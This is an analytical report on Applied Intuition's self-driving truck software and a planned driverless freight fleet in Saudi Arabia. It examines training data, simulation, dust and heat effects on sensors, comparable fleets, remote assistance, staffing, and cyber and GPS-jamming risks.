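SDS learns from recordings of human driving and from artificial data. In the simplest form of this training, engineers give a network the sensor readings from a journey, have it predict the path the human driver took, and adjust it to reduce the error. They repeat this a huge number of times. Applied Intuition has not published how much of its training data comes from trucks.

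Raw recordings are cheap, but labelled ones, in which each vehicle, lane and distance is marked, are expensive. Strong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, tried to get round this with YouTube. All seven worked at Applied Intuition, three of them as interns. They took about two million samples of driving video, with no labels at all, and used existing AI models as "teachers" to produce approximate ones:

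- One teacher estimated the position of every pixel in three dimensions and the movement of the camera.
- Another sorted the pixels into seven classes, such as road, vehicle and pedestrian.
- Two more picked out people and vehicles and tracked them. Combined with the 3D positions, the tracks showed which objects were really moving and which only seemed to because the camera was.

The teacher models received each whole clip, but the new model, LFG, received only the first few frames. It was trained to match the teachers' output for both those frames and the later ones, so it had to learn how a traffic scene develops. Errors on the later frames counted ten times as much as errors on the first few.

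To test whether this helped with driving, Strong and colleagues froze the model, added a small component that chooses a path, and trained that component on labelled data from NAVSIM. This benchmark uses recorded car journeys and scores planned paths out of 100 on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. LFG scored 85.2 with a single front camera, beating three systems with more sensors, but a fourth, DiffusionDrive, scored 88.1 with three cameras and lidar. With a tenth of the labels, LFG scored 81.4 and DiffusionDrive 72.6.

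The free video seems to reduce the need for labels more than it improves the final result. When Strong and colleagues doubled the amount of video, the score with 1% of the labels rose from 66.3 to 76.6, while the score with all the labels slipped to 84.8. This could still help a developer in a country where it starts with few labelled recordings.

A more basic limit for heavy trucks is that LFG forecasts only three to six frames ahead, at most three seconds at the frame rates used in training, while the truck in the example above needs about six seconds to stop. NAVSIM is also a lenient test in one respect, because the other vehicles do not react to what the software does.

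Strong and colleagues do not mention SDS in the paper's main text, and Applied Intuition has not said that SDS uses the model. The results are good evidence that the company can do competitive driving research, but they don't measure how well its trucks drive.

### Simulation and updates

A test truck might drive for months before it meets a broken-down pickup in its lane, so engineers want to reuse the recording to test each new version of the software. Replaying the recording works only until the new version does something different from the real truck. If the real truck braked and the new software steers left, the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. Applied Intuition's *Introducing Neural Sim* explains that any large gap between the simulated and recorded positions makes the sensor data invalid.

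Applied Intuition's Neural Sim turns a recording into a three-dimensional scene and generates what the cameras, lidar and radar would have measured from a new position. Engineers can then run a "closed-loop" test, in which the software's actions change what happens next and other vehicles respond. Applied Intuition (2025) said in October that it was running thousands of these simulations a day for SDS. The company uses about a dozen measures of how closely the simulations match reality, but did not publish the values.

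A rebuilt scene is most reliable close to the path the truck actually took, and how other drivers would have responded to a different path is always partly a guess. For trucks, accurate physics matters as much as realistic images. If the simulated truck stopped in 56 metres and the real one needed 73, a photorealistic test would be dangerously misleading.

After a new version passes in simulation, the company sends it to the trucks, which collect more data for the next version. A correction for one situation can worsen the response to another, so engineers have to rerun old scenarios with every version. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a faulty update could affect two thousand trucks on the same day unless the company releases it in stages.

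### The Isuzu programme in Japan

The best evidence of how SDS handles a truck on public roads should come from Japan. Isuzu and Applied Intuition formed a partnership in August 2024 (Applied Intuition, 2024) and have run trucks with safety drivers on the Shin-Tomei Expressway since 2025. In October 2025, Isuzu and three other truck makers began joint tests on the same road, according to UD Trucks' *Commencement of Demonstration Tests* (2025).

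In those tests, roadside equipment between the Surugawan-Numazu and Hamamatsu service areas warns the trucks about merging traffic and hazards ahead. Isuzu argues in its slides that heavy trucks need this kind of support because they take so long to speed up and slow down. The Saudi announcement did not mention any roadside equipment.

Isuzu then planned three steps, according to ZigWheels' *Isuzu to start public autonomous truck demo in Japan by Jan. 2026*. From January 2026, one Giga 8x4 heavy truck would carry parts five days a week between Isuzu's warehouses in Tochigi and Aichi, with a safety driver always on board. In 2027 Isuzu would add 30 trucks able to handle more complicated traffic. It would launch a Level 4 truck in 2028 if the first two steps went well.

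In March 2026, Applied Intuition (2026) said that second-generation trucks would now carry commercial cargo daily on a 450-kilometre route between the two prefectures. These trucks are supposed to handle toll gates, junctions, traffic lights and pedestrians as well as the expressway. The company did not say how much of the route the software drives. In the January plan, the self-driving part appears to have been only the roughly 100-kilometre stretch between the two service areas.

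Few results have been published. In September 2026, News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full Development of Second-Generation AI Truck* reported that a test truck had let a vehicle pass before merging into traffic, and had detected an obstacle and changed lanes by itself. Isuzu's developers said that one of their biggest difficulties was collecting enough examples of rare events. The two companies' accounts do not give the number of trucks now running, the distance driven or how often a safety driver had to take over. The last figure would be the most useful, because a short video cannot show whether a truck needs help once in 100 kilometres or once in 100,000.

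Isuzu is aiming for Level 4 in the year ending 31 March 2028, which it calls fiscal 2027 and Applied Intuition calls fiscal 2028. The schedule is tight because Isuzu's new test course for self-driving trucks and buses in Hokkaido will not be fully open until September 2027, according to Automotive World's *Isuzu to launch Japan’s first dedicated autonomous driving test course*. That leaves about seven months before the fiscal year ends.

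If Isuzu meets the date, its partnership with Applied Intuition will have taken 43 months to produce a Level 4 truck. Humain and Applied Intuition gave themselves 40 to 52 months to put thousands of trucks on the road in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi project should go faster because they can reuse some of the Japanese work, but it is also far more ambitious.

None of Applied Intuition's accounts of SDS describes a truck driving on a public road with nobody in the cab, and the company's news page listed no driverless truck service between early October and mid-November.

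### What came from Embark

Applied Intuition gained much of its early trucking knowledge by buying Embark Technology, a company founded in San Francisco in 2016. Embark had developed self-driving software for long-distance trucks and delivered a Kenworth tractor fitted with it to the haulier Knight-Swift. In March 2023 news broke that Embark was laying off about 70% of its employees, according to Trucking Info's *Applied Intuition Acquires Embark Technology*. Applied Intuition agreed to buy Embark in May and completed the deal on 2 August for about $71 million in cash (Applied Intuition, 2023).

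Applied Intuition got Embark's software, internal tools and data in the purchase, and the companies expected key employees to stay. Embark was retiring its 24 test trucks, so the purchase did not include a working fleet. Embark had driven more than 1.5 million highway miles in self-driving mode, all under human supervision, FreightWaves reported. Applied Intuition has not said how much of Embark's code remains in SDS. With the move to end-to-end networks, Embark's driving recordings may now be more useful than its code.

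If 2,000 of the planned Saudi trucks each made a round trip between Riyadh and Jeddah every two days, they would cover 1.9 million kilometres a day. They would pass Embark's seven-year total of 1.5 million miles (2.4 million kilometres) on the second day. An event that happens once in ten million kilometres of driving would happen to one of the trucks about every five days.

### Moving the system to other vehicles and countries

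Applied Intuition's descriptions of its self-driving system (SDS) suggest a family of related systems, although the company wrote in its Saudi announcement that "SDS works on any machine that moves". The mining version depends on lidar, while the car version in Japan uses none. The company also says that its systems use different sensors, computers and controls on land, in the air and at sea.

The simulator, the training methods and the tools for collecting data are still useful for any vehicle. Some of what a network has learned can also carry over, since a pedestrian looks much the same from a car as from a truck. The company claims, in a headline on its news page, that it made a crop sprayer autonomous in 30 days. But a sprayer works in a field without traffic, and showing that a machine is safe among other people can take far longer than getting it to drive itself.

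Bringing SDS to a new country requires local testing and data. In June, less than a year after launching SDS for cars, Applied Intuition (2026) announced that it was bringing the product to Japan. The company first had to set up test vehicles there and collect data on Japanese roads, driving habits and rules. It was introducing only driver assistance, and a driverless truck would need much stronger evidence.

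Each source of Applied Intuition's driving experience only partly matches trucking in Saudi Arabia. Its current highway trucking experience comes from Japan, where traffic drives on the left. Saudi traffic drives on the right, so slower vehicles and merging cars are on the opposite side. SDS for cars has driven on the right in the United States and Europe, but a car is much lighter than a truck and has no trailer. Embark's recordings are of trucks driving on the right, but they are at least three years old and come from American roads, which have different signs and driving habits and less blowing sand.

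The truck would also need new tests. Engineers would have to measure how it brakes and steers, with an empty trailer and a full one, before they could trust a simulation of it. They would also have to recheck detection, because changing the position of the sensors changes the data that the network receives. Then they would test the truck with safety drivers on each route, in both directions and at night. Much of this has to wait until the partners choose a truck.

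## Heat, dust and desert roads

The Saudi trucks will have to drive through dust storms and in 45°C heat, unlike Isuzu's trucks in Japan. Applied Intuition describes the kingdom as "one of the world's most demanding environments for trucking". Heat mostly wears out parts. Dust is a bigger problem for the driving system because it can hide the road while the truck is moving at full speed.

### What dust does to the sensors

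Cameras use light with wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres and lidar uses 0.75 to 1.5, according to *GO* (2025), which presents a dataset for off-road robots. Airborne dust grains are mostly about that size or larger, so they block and scatter the light. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long and pass through the dust with little loss. For this reason, *FogDrive* (2026), a set of artificial driving data for fog, leaves its radar readings unaltered. It considers water droplets of 1 to 40 micrometres, but much of the dust in a storm falls in the same range.

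Dust lowers the contrast in a camera's image until a pale pickup looks the same as the air around it. *FogDrive* uses the usual definition of visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Lidar is affected further because its light must travel out and back through the dust. If dust weakens infrared as much as visible light, an object at the limit of visibility returns 5% of 5%, or one four-hundredth, of the laser light it would return in clear air. The dust also reflects some of each pulse back to the sensor, which creates false points that the software may mistake for an obstacle.

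Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues produced both effects in a garage for *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021). They put a car 16 metres from two lidars and a truck 40 metres away, then released clouds of fine powder 6 metres in front of the sensors. The lidars could still detect both vehicles through a thin cloud, but a dense one hid them completely. The team described the clouds only as low or high density, so the results can't be converted into a visibility in metres.

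Software can remove some of the false points. In an experiment in *Autoware in Construction* (2026), which tests open-source driving software for building sites, a vehicle raised a thick dust cloud in front of some traffic cones and a mannequin. The dust returned weaker echoes than the objects behind it, so a filter could discard the weakest echoes and keep the cones. But a filter can't restore an object whose echo never came back, and because dark objects also return little light, a filter strict enough for a storm might delete a black tyre lying in the road.

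Radar is the obvious fallback when lidar fails. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, drove a robot along two tunnel routes, each once in clear air and once in dense artificial smoke. In one smoky run, corrupted lidar data made the robot's estimated position drift badly. In the other, the lidar stopped sending updates. A program trained only on clear-air data detected both failures and switched to radar for positioning. The team had no independent record of the robot's path, so they could show that it kept estimating its position, but not how accurately.

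A truck would also need a faster switch. The program averaged its fault score over 50 lidar scans, or about ten seconds, although a severe fault would trigger the switch sooner. It marked the lidar as stale after 1.5 seconds without data. At 80 km/h, a truck covers 33 metres in 1.5 seconds and 220 metres in ten.

Radar produces a coarse picture and can't detect lane markings. It can detect a large stationary object through dust, but often has trouble distinguishing a stopped pickup from a crash barrier or an overhead sign. It could help a truck stop in a storm, but it is a poor basis for continuing at full speed.

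A desert storm that lasts for hours is a harsher test than powder in a garage, dust behind one vehicle or smoke in a tunnel. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2021 research survey, found hardly any sensor testing in sandstorms. It attributed this to a lack of attention and to the fact that even humans cannot drive in such weather.

### Dirty covers, low sun and camels

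Dust also settles on the sensors, and tests with water give some idea of how little it takes to blind one. In the spray tests of *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a lidar without a rotating outer housing lost 96% of its measurable points after a thin film of water formed in front of its optics. The spray did not affect the radar.

Software can detect a dirty sensor cover by looking for a patch of the image that stays blurred while the scene moves past, or by comparing one sensor's readings with another's. Developers generally clean covers with air jets, washer fluid or small wipers. In a desert, the truck has to carry enough fluid for a long route, and wiping dry sand across a cover scratches it. The American company Kodiak AI says in its annual report for 2025 that it puts the sensors in replaceable pods on the truck's mirrors. It says a technician can swap a pod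 in less time than it takes to change a tyre, though the technician has to reach the truck first.

Glare is a daily problem on a road that runs broadly east to west, like the one between Riyadh and Jeddah. In a test in *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of several lidars, a car drove towards a xenon lamp that reached 200,000 lux at the sensor. Near the brightest point, the lidars got almost no data from the targets, the road or the wall ahead. The lamp was probably much harsher than an evening sun, so this is a worst case.

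Sand also drifts across Saudi desert roads, where it hides lane markings and reduces grip. Camels wander onto the roads, sometimes at night, and a neural network trained on recordings from Japan and the United States would have few examples of them to learn from.

### What heat does to the truck

The new problem in the Saudi heat is keeping the self-driving computers cool, since engines and brakes already work there in half a million ordinary trucks. The computers give off heat, and the cooling system removes it more slowly when the outside air is hotter. If a computer's casing must stay below 85°C, it can be 60 degrees hotter than the air on a 25°C day but only 35 degrees hotter on a 50°C day, so the same airflow removes about 40% less heat. An overheated computer shuts off or slows down, which delays braking decisions. For harsh conditions, Kodiak equips its trucks with what the company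 calls "hardened, military-spec" computers.

Heat shortens battery life. A common rule of thumb is that every extra 10 degrees halves the life of a lead-acid battery. A weak battery can delay an ordinary truck's start, but a driverless truck may need stored power to steer and brake after its main supply fails, so it has to test its batteries continually.

Heat also damages tyres. An underinflated tyre flexes more as it rolls, which heats it further, and on hot asphalt under a full load it may burst. A driverless truck has no driver who might notice it pulling to one side, so it needs pressure and temperature sensors on its wheels, including those of each trailer it picks up.

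Engineers can solve all of these problems, though the fixes add some cost and weight. The partners could test most of these fixes in a hot chamber or during one Saudi summer with safety drivers on board.

### How fast a truck can drive in dust

Poor visibility sets a harder limit. A truck must be able to stop within the distance it can see. With the half-second delay and the braking of 4 m/s² used earlier, and only 50 metres of view, its speed *v* has to satisfy:

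0.5*v* + *v*²/8 ≤ 50

The highest speed that does so is 18.1 metres per second, or about 65 km/h. Sand on the road lowers that speed further. The last column of the table assumes braking at only 2 m/s², as on a slippery surface.

| Distance the truck can see | Highest safe speed, good grip | Highest safe speed, poor grip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 95 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 30 m | 49 km/h | 36 km/h |
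| 20 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |

These figures are generous because they assume the system identifies an obstacle the moment it comes into view. If the software needs one more second to distinguish a pickup from a thicker patch of dust, the limit at 50 metres drops from 65 to 54 km/h.

Better sensors on the trucks would not fully solve the problem, because other drivers still couldn't see through the dust. The braking figures in Isuzu's slides imply that a car travelling at 100 km/h needs nearly 80 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If that driver first sees a slow or stationary truck at 50 metres, the car will probably hit it. In thick dust, a self-driving truck should therefore usually slow down early and then leave the road at a rest area or depot, stopping on the hard shoulder only as a last resort.

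This is awkward for a large fleet. In the earlier example of 2,000 trucks working between Riyadh and Jeddah, about 1,000 would be on the road at any moment. A storm covering 100 kilometres of the route would catch around 105 of them, all of which would need somewhere to park. After the storm, they would reach the depots at around the same time.

The time lost to dust looks small over a year. Ten days of complete standstill would take up 2.7% of a fleet's working time, and slowing from 80 to 40 km/h over 100 kilometres adds 75 minutes to a trip. But the plan's selling point is freight that moves around the clock, and a factory manager waiting for parts would care more about the bad days than the yearly average. Human drivers also have to slow down in dust, but some keep going when they shouldn't, so a self-driving fleet that followed strict limits might stop sooner than its competitors.

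### How far the mining experience helps

Applied Intuition responds to doubts about the desert mainly by pointing to its mining work with Komatsu. It argues that mining also involves heat, dust, rough ground and remote sites, and that many of the problems it is solving there are ones it will face in Saudi Arabia.

This is a fair point about the hardware. A computer that stays cool and dust-free in a mine has a good chance of staying that way on a highway, and recordings from dusty mines can help engineers build better filters. Experience of remote sites should also carry over. In April, Applied Intuition (2026) announced that it would automate haulage at an Australian quarry run by the building materials company Heidelberg Materials, using software that runs on the vehicle and doesn't need a constant connection. That would be useful on Saudi roads with patchy mobile coverage.

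Driving in a mine differs from driving on a public road. A mine closed to the public has no family cars or pedestrians, as Al Majalla points out. Its operator can track every vehicle, spray the roads to keep dust down, and halt the whole site if the air gets too dusty. No haulier can do that on Road 40. Mine trucks are also slow. With the same delay and braking as before, a vehicle stops in 21 metres at 40 km/h, compared with 73 metres at 80 km/h. The dust is different too, since much of it in a mine is thrown up by the vehicle ahead and soon clears.

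Komatsu's long record with self-driving haul trucks is not Applied Intuition's. Komatsu put its first ones into commercial service in 2008, nine years before Applied Intuition was founded. The Saudi announcement doesn't include the number of mining trucks now running on Applied Intuition's software, the hours they have run, or the temperatures they have run in. In thick dust, those trucks would most need their radar software, which was still unfinished in June.

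### Kodiak's trucks in the Permian Basin

The Permian Basin, an oil region in West Texas and eastern New Mexico, is a better comparison. Trucks with nobody in the cab carry sand there for oil and gas wells. They run on Kodiak's software and belong to its customer, Atlas Energy Solutions. Kodiak had delivered 37 of them by the end of September 2026 and expected to reach the mid-40s by the end of the year, as Wallace (2026) reported in *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

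The trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work by the end of September, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Kodiak's annual report gave the total nine months earlier as 10,700 hours. Al Majalla wrote that the fleet had driven 40,000 hours in three months and moved 300,000 tonnes. The 40,000 must be the running total at the end of June, because otherwise only about 7,000 hours would be left for the other six months.

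On that reading, the fleet worked about 18,000 hours from July to September, or between five and six hours a day for each of roughly 36 trucks. That is well short of the 20 hours a day that Al Majalla suggests a self-driving truck could work. The trucks may be capable of more, since the paid hours may leave out time spent waiting or loading, and demand for sand varies.

The trucks are also slow. On the first driverless delivery, in May 2024, a truck took two hours and seven minutes to cover 21 miles (34 kilometres), the trade magazine CCJ reported. It averaged 10 mph (16 km/h) and never exceeded 15 mph (24 km/h). In November 2025, Tank Transport described speeds often under 20 mph (32 km/h).

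Nearly all of this driving is probably on private roads. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, told Transport Topics in July 2024 that all the driverless Atlas routes would be on private roads. In its annual report for 2025, Kodiak still limits its completed safety case to "off-highway" driving. Kodiak's competitor Aurora and the haulier Detmar later announced 30 self-driving sand trucks for the region, to start in 2026. Aurora said they would be the first there to haul sand on public roads, according to the oil industry magazine JPT.

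Kodiak AI says its Permian trucks manage dust storms and flash floods, and its software is designed to recognise dust devils. The claim is believable, but low speed makes these conditions much easier to handle. At 32 km/h, a truck with the braking assumed above stops in less than 15 metres, so it could keep driving safely in dust that would force a highway truck to slow down. The total distance is also modest. At an average of 16 km/h, 58,000 hours comes to about 930,000 kilometres, which 2,000 trucks running between Riyadh and Jeddah would cover in half a day.

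Kodiak uses simulation technology from Applied Intuition, but that doesn't give Applied Intuition the desert recordings, which Kodiak describes as proprietary.

Kodiak's experience also shows how long the move from private roads to highways can take. It began commercial driverless work for Atlas in December 2024. In September, Kodiak AI (2026) said it was on track to start a driverless highway service by the end of 2026, and at the beginning of December it was still preparing for the launch. The first service will use five trucks for IKEA on 219 miles (352 kilometres) of the highway between Dallas and Houston. Kodiak says it chose to start in Texas partly because of the state's "relatively moderate climate".

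## Running a fleet with nobody in the cab

Besides driving, a truck driver inspects the vehicle, refuels it, secures the load, carries the papers and deals with whatever goes wrong on the way. A driverless fleet needs other people to do this work. Humain and Applied Intuition have not published an operating model, so the example below, a container going from Jeddah to Riyadh, follows the usual industry arrangement.

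### From the port to the warehouse

A human driver collects the container in an ordinary truck, perhaps after hours in a queue, and takes it to a transfer yard beside the highway. Staff there check the trailer's tyres, brakes, lights and door seals. They couple the trailer to a self-driving tractor, connect the air hoses and electrical cable, clean the sensors and fill the tank. The driving system then runs a self-test, and a staff member releases the truck.

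The truck drives about 950 kilometres to a second yard outside Riyadh. If it burns 35 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres, it needs about 330 litres. Most long-distance tractors can carry that much, so it doesn't have to refuel on the way. The freight documents can be sent electronically. At the second yard, another human driver picks up the trailer and takes it to the warehouse. Al Majalla predicts that human drivers will also keep working in ports and cities.

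Kodiak AI's sand trucks in the Permian Basin work in a similar way. The company says they start and finish in fixed "launch and landing zones", that staff in a command centre can watch them, and that field crews service them.

Sealed containers suit driverless trucks because nobody has to touch the load during the trip. Steel pipes on an open trailer are harder to haul without a driver, since straps can work loose and a driver would stop to tighten them.

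The yards would be large. In the earlier example of 2,000 trucks between Riyadh and Jeddah, 1,000 loads a day leave each end, or one every 86 seconds. If a team needs half an hour to inspect and couple each trailer, each end needs about 21 teams working around the clock. A half-hour stop at each end would also add about 8% to a 12-hour drive from Jeddah but 20% to a five-hour drive from Dammam, which is another reason to prefer long routes.

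The alternative is to let the truck drive all the way to the customer. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* says its trucks can "deliver directly to customer endpoints". Direct delivery saves the cost of a yard, but the software has to handle city streets and loading bays as well as the highway.

### Breakdowns, crashes and police checks

A truck that bursts a tyre halfway to Riyadh can detect the loss of pressure and pull onto the shoulder, but it can't put out warning triangles or change the wheel. If each truck needed roadside help once every 100,000 kilometres, the 2,000 trucks would need 19 rescues a day. With repair crews stationed every 150 kilometres, the nearest would be up to an hour's drive away.

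An operator can shorten the wait for roadside help by sending a mechanic along. Aurora's second-generation trucks, launched in July, do not need anyone in the cab, but a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes be on board, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). This could make sense for the first few trucks on a new route, but doing it for thousands would bring back most of the staff the software was supposed to replace.

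Crashes are harder to deal with when a truck has no driver. OSAC's *Saudi Arabia Country Security Report* (2026), which the US State Department's security advisory council wrote for Americans abroad, says people in a crash must stay until the traffic police or Najm, a contractor that assesses accidents, arrives. A driverless truck can stay where it is, but it can't help an injured person or tell the police what happened. Police may also detain drivers until they decide who was at fault, a procedure that doesn't fit a driverless truck.

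Residents told OSAC that the police take about an hour to arrive on average, partly because many places have no street address. A truck that sends its exact coordinates should be easy to find. OSAC also warns that first responders generally cannot reach areas outside the major cities. That warning probably overstates the problem on a main highway, but an operator would be unwise to rely on an ambulance or fire engine arriving quickly.

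Police checks also need a procedure that lets an officer make the truck pull over and then reach someone who can answer questions about it. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has a separate team that handles crashes and works with emergency services. In early 2026, Aurora was still testing how its trucks pass through weigh stations, according to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). A Saudi fleet would need Arabic-speaking staff on call around the clock, and highway police who know how to contact them.

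### What remote assistants do

Sometimes a truck is working properly but its software can't determine what to do. During tests, one of Aurora's trucks came across a funeral procession with a police motorcyclist directing traffic. Transport Topics reported that the truck slowed down and contacted a remote specialist, who looked at the scene and advised it to proceed. In this kind of help, called remote assistance, staff typically see live pictures from the truck's cameras and a map of its position, and they answer a question or approve the truck's next move.

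Remote staff usually do not steer the trucks. Aurora (2026) told the US senator Edward Markey in February that its specialists can only give information or advice. The truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla is an exception among robotaxi companies, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Kodiak has partnered with the remote-driving company Vay for certain low-speed situations. Low-speed remote driving could help a Saudi operator move a stranded truck out of the way without waiting for a crew.

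Network delay makes remote driving dangerous at highway speed. Data takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between Waymo's cars and its American staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A truck at 80 km/h covers 5.6 metres in 250 milliseconds, and it would travel farther while the remote driver reacted and the command travelled back.

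Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Federal investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, but it requests help when it can't interpret the scene, so it may not detect that the advice is wrong.

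### How many trucks one person can support

Few companies publish staffing figures. Before its driverless launch in 2025, Aurora initially aimed for one person for every ten trucks, Transport Topics reported. Aurora did not give Markey a current ratio.

Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment, so there are fewer moving cars per person. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the average speed is 20 mph, about 1,200 cars are moving at once, or 17 for each person on duty. This is only a rough guide for trucks, because city driving raises different problems from highway driving.

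About 1,000 of the 2,000 trucks in the Riyadh–Jeddah example would be on the road at once. They would need about 60 people on duty if each person covered 17 trucks, or 100 if each covered ten. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts and alternate between three and four days a week, an average of 42 hours. At those hours, it takes four people to staff one desk around the clock, so the fleet would have to employ about 240 to 400 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

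The right number depends on how often the trucks request help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles do. Trucks on Saudi highways could request it often. OSAC advises against driving at night outside the largest cities because of unmarked roadworks, livestock, and people driving without lights or in the wrong direction.

An average also doesn't show how much work the busiest hour could bring. If a dust storm stopped 105 trucks and each needed five minutes of attention, 60 people could deal with them in ten minutes. If a fault stopped all 1,000 trucks on the road, the same team would need well over an hour.

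### When the connection drops

Mobile coverage will vary along a desert route. 5G reached 89% of the Saudi population in the first half of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves 89% 5G population coverage in H1* (2026). But most Saudis live in cities, so the figure could be high even if long stretches of highway had no 5G. A truck can use older mobile networks or a satellite link as a backup.

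Losing the connection shouldn't affect how a truck drives. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if a specialist doesn't answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. An operator still has to decide how long a truck may continue without a link. Stopping at once would leave trucks parked in every dead zone, but a truck that continues can't get help or be told about a closed road ahead. At 80 km/h, a truck crosses a 20-kilometre gap in 15 minutes, so a sensible rule might let it drive through known gaps but make it stop at the next rest area if the link stays down longer than expected.

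How a driverless truck stops depends on the fault. A truck that has only lost its connection can drive on to a depot. One with a damaged sensor may have to slow down and use the nearest wide shoulder. If a truck can no longer steer reliably, it may have to brake in its lane, which keeps it from driving into something but forces other drivers to avoid it. In each case, the software has to detect which parts still work, choose the best place the truck can reach, switch on the hazard lights, stop and hold the brakes. The truck then reports its position if it has a signal.

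### Computing in the truck and in data centres

The truck's own computers must do everything needed to drive and to stop safely, because braking can't wait for an answer from a distant computer.

The truck also produces too much data to send continuously. If a truck has ten cameras, each producing 10 megabits a second after compression, it generates 45 gigabytes an hour, or 540 gigabytes on the trip from Jeddah. A fleet would more likely send short clips of unusual events over the mobile network and copy the rest at the yards.

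A data centre suits work that can wait, such as training new models, running simulations and storing recordings. It can also assign loads to trucks, distribute updates and connect trucks with remote assistants. These jobs need a dependable service but little computing power.

Humain could supply all of this if Applied Intuition moved the work from its own infrastructure. Keeping the recordings in the kingdom may make approval easier, because they will contain faces, number plates and detailed pictures of ports. Hancock lists Saudi laws on data sovereignty and personal data among the reasons demand for data centres is growing there.

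The fleet would need only a small part of Humain's planned capacity. Humain is building an 18,000-processor supercomputer with Nvidia. If each processor uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the machine would draw 36 megawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts planned for 2030. Even if Humain used the whole machine for trucks, Applied Intuition could rent similar computing elsewhere. Humain's data centres could speed up development and keep more of it local, but they wouldn't solve any of the hard problems of driving.

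### Drone strikes on data centres

Data centres in the Gulf have already come under attack. In early March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and one that landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. The attacks forced the centres offline and disrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

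A similar strike on a Humain data centre should not make a truck crash, as long as the driving software runs on board. But if dispatch and remote assistance depended on that one site, trucks would finish their trips and get no new ones, and any that needed advice would have to stop.

The standard defence is to keep a second copy of these services running somewhere else. The copy has to be far away, since the March strikes hit several sites within days. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions of the world, but a Saudi fleet that had to keep its data in the kingdom would have fewer options. Riyadh and Jeddah are far apart, but attackers have fired missiles at both, according to OSAC. The danger has not passed, as the authorities issued and then lifted warnings in Riyadh in September, according to Arab News' *Saudi Civil Defense issues, then lifts warnings of potential danger in Riyadh*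 (2026).

### Bad updates and stolen keys

Because the trucks all run the same software, an intrusion could spread as widely as a faulty update. Al Majalla warns that a large breach could disable an entire fleet.

Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages and keeping the old version ready to restore. This catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a new version has a dangerous fault that appears, on average, once every million kilometres. Twenty trucks each driving 950 kilometres a day would cover 133,000 kilometres in a week, with only about a one-in-eight chance of encountering the fault. Once all 2,000 trucks had the update, the fault would appear about twice a day. A longer trial would help but would also delay urgent fixes.

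The developer signs each software update with a secret digital key, and the truck refuses any update without a valid signature. A thief with the key could make malicious software look genuine, so companies keep such keys in special hardware that never releases them and require several people to approve each signature. If a key is stolen anyway, they can tell the trucks to stop trusting it, but a truck without a connection won't receive that instruction.

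Attackers can also get in through staff accounts. OSAC reports that Iranian hacking groups have used fake emails to steal login details. In a letter published with Aurora's, the robotaxi company May Mobility describes a defence in which the vehicle and the computer contacting it must each prove their identity with a digital certificate. This blocks computers without a valid certificate, but it may not stop an intruder who has taken over an employee's computer.

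Aurora argues that an intruder could not drive its trucks, because the system doesn't accept remote commands to steer, brake or accelerate. This is a strong protection against someone who breaks into the remote assistance system, but a weaker one against someone who can install new software, since software may enforce that restriction.

An attacker could also cause disruption without steering the trucks, by ordering the whole fleet to stop. An operator might want that command for emergencies, but it would leave 1,000 trucks standing along the road between Riyadh and Jeddah, about one every two kilometres in each direction. Operators can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve the order, or by sending trucks to rest areas in groups.

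### Jammed satellite positioning

Satellite interference has probably affected drivers in Saudi Arabia already. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals with noise, while spoofing sends false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Gulf states have aimed jammers at their own shores during the war to ward off Iranian drones, accepting the disruption to civilian life. Combs (2026) reports in *What is GPS jamming and spoofing* that monitors showed problems in March, including false locations for users in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries.

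Most of the evidence of GPS disruption on roads comes from the Emirates. Khaleej Times' *GPS disruptions in UAE* (2026) reported that navigation apps placed drivers far from where they were. There seem to be no published measurements of how often this happens on Saudi highways. In *Implementation of GNSS Signal Monitoring and Reporting System to Support RFI Mitigation* (2026), a May paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the Saudi government proposed a national system to detect interference. The system would use ground sensors, but it is meant to warn aircraft.

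A self-driving truck can stay in its lane without satellites because its cameras detect the markings, but it needs to know its position to find exits, rest areas and the boundaries of its approved route. Receivers that use several satellite systems are harder to fool than GPS-only receivers, but interference usually affects all of the systems at once, according to gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026). Europe's Galileo satellites send authenticated signals, which help a receiver detect forgeries but can't give it a position when a jammer drowns them out.

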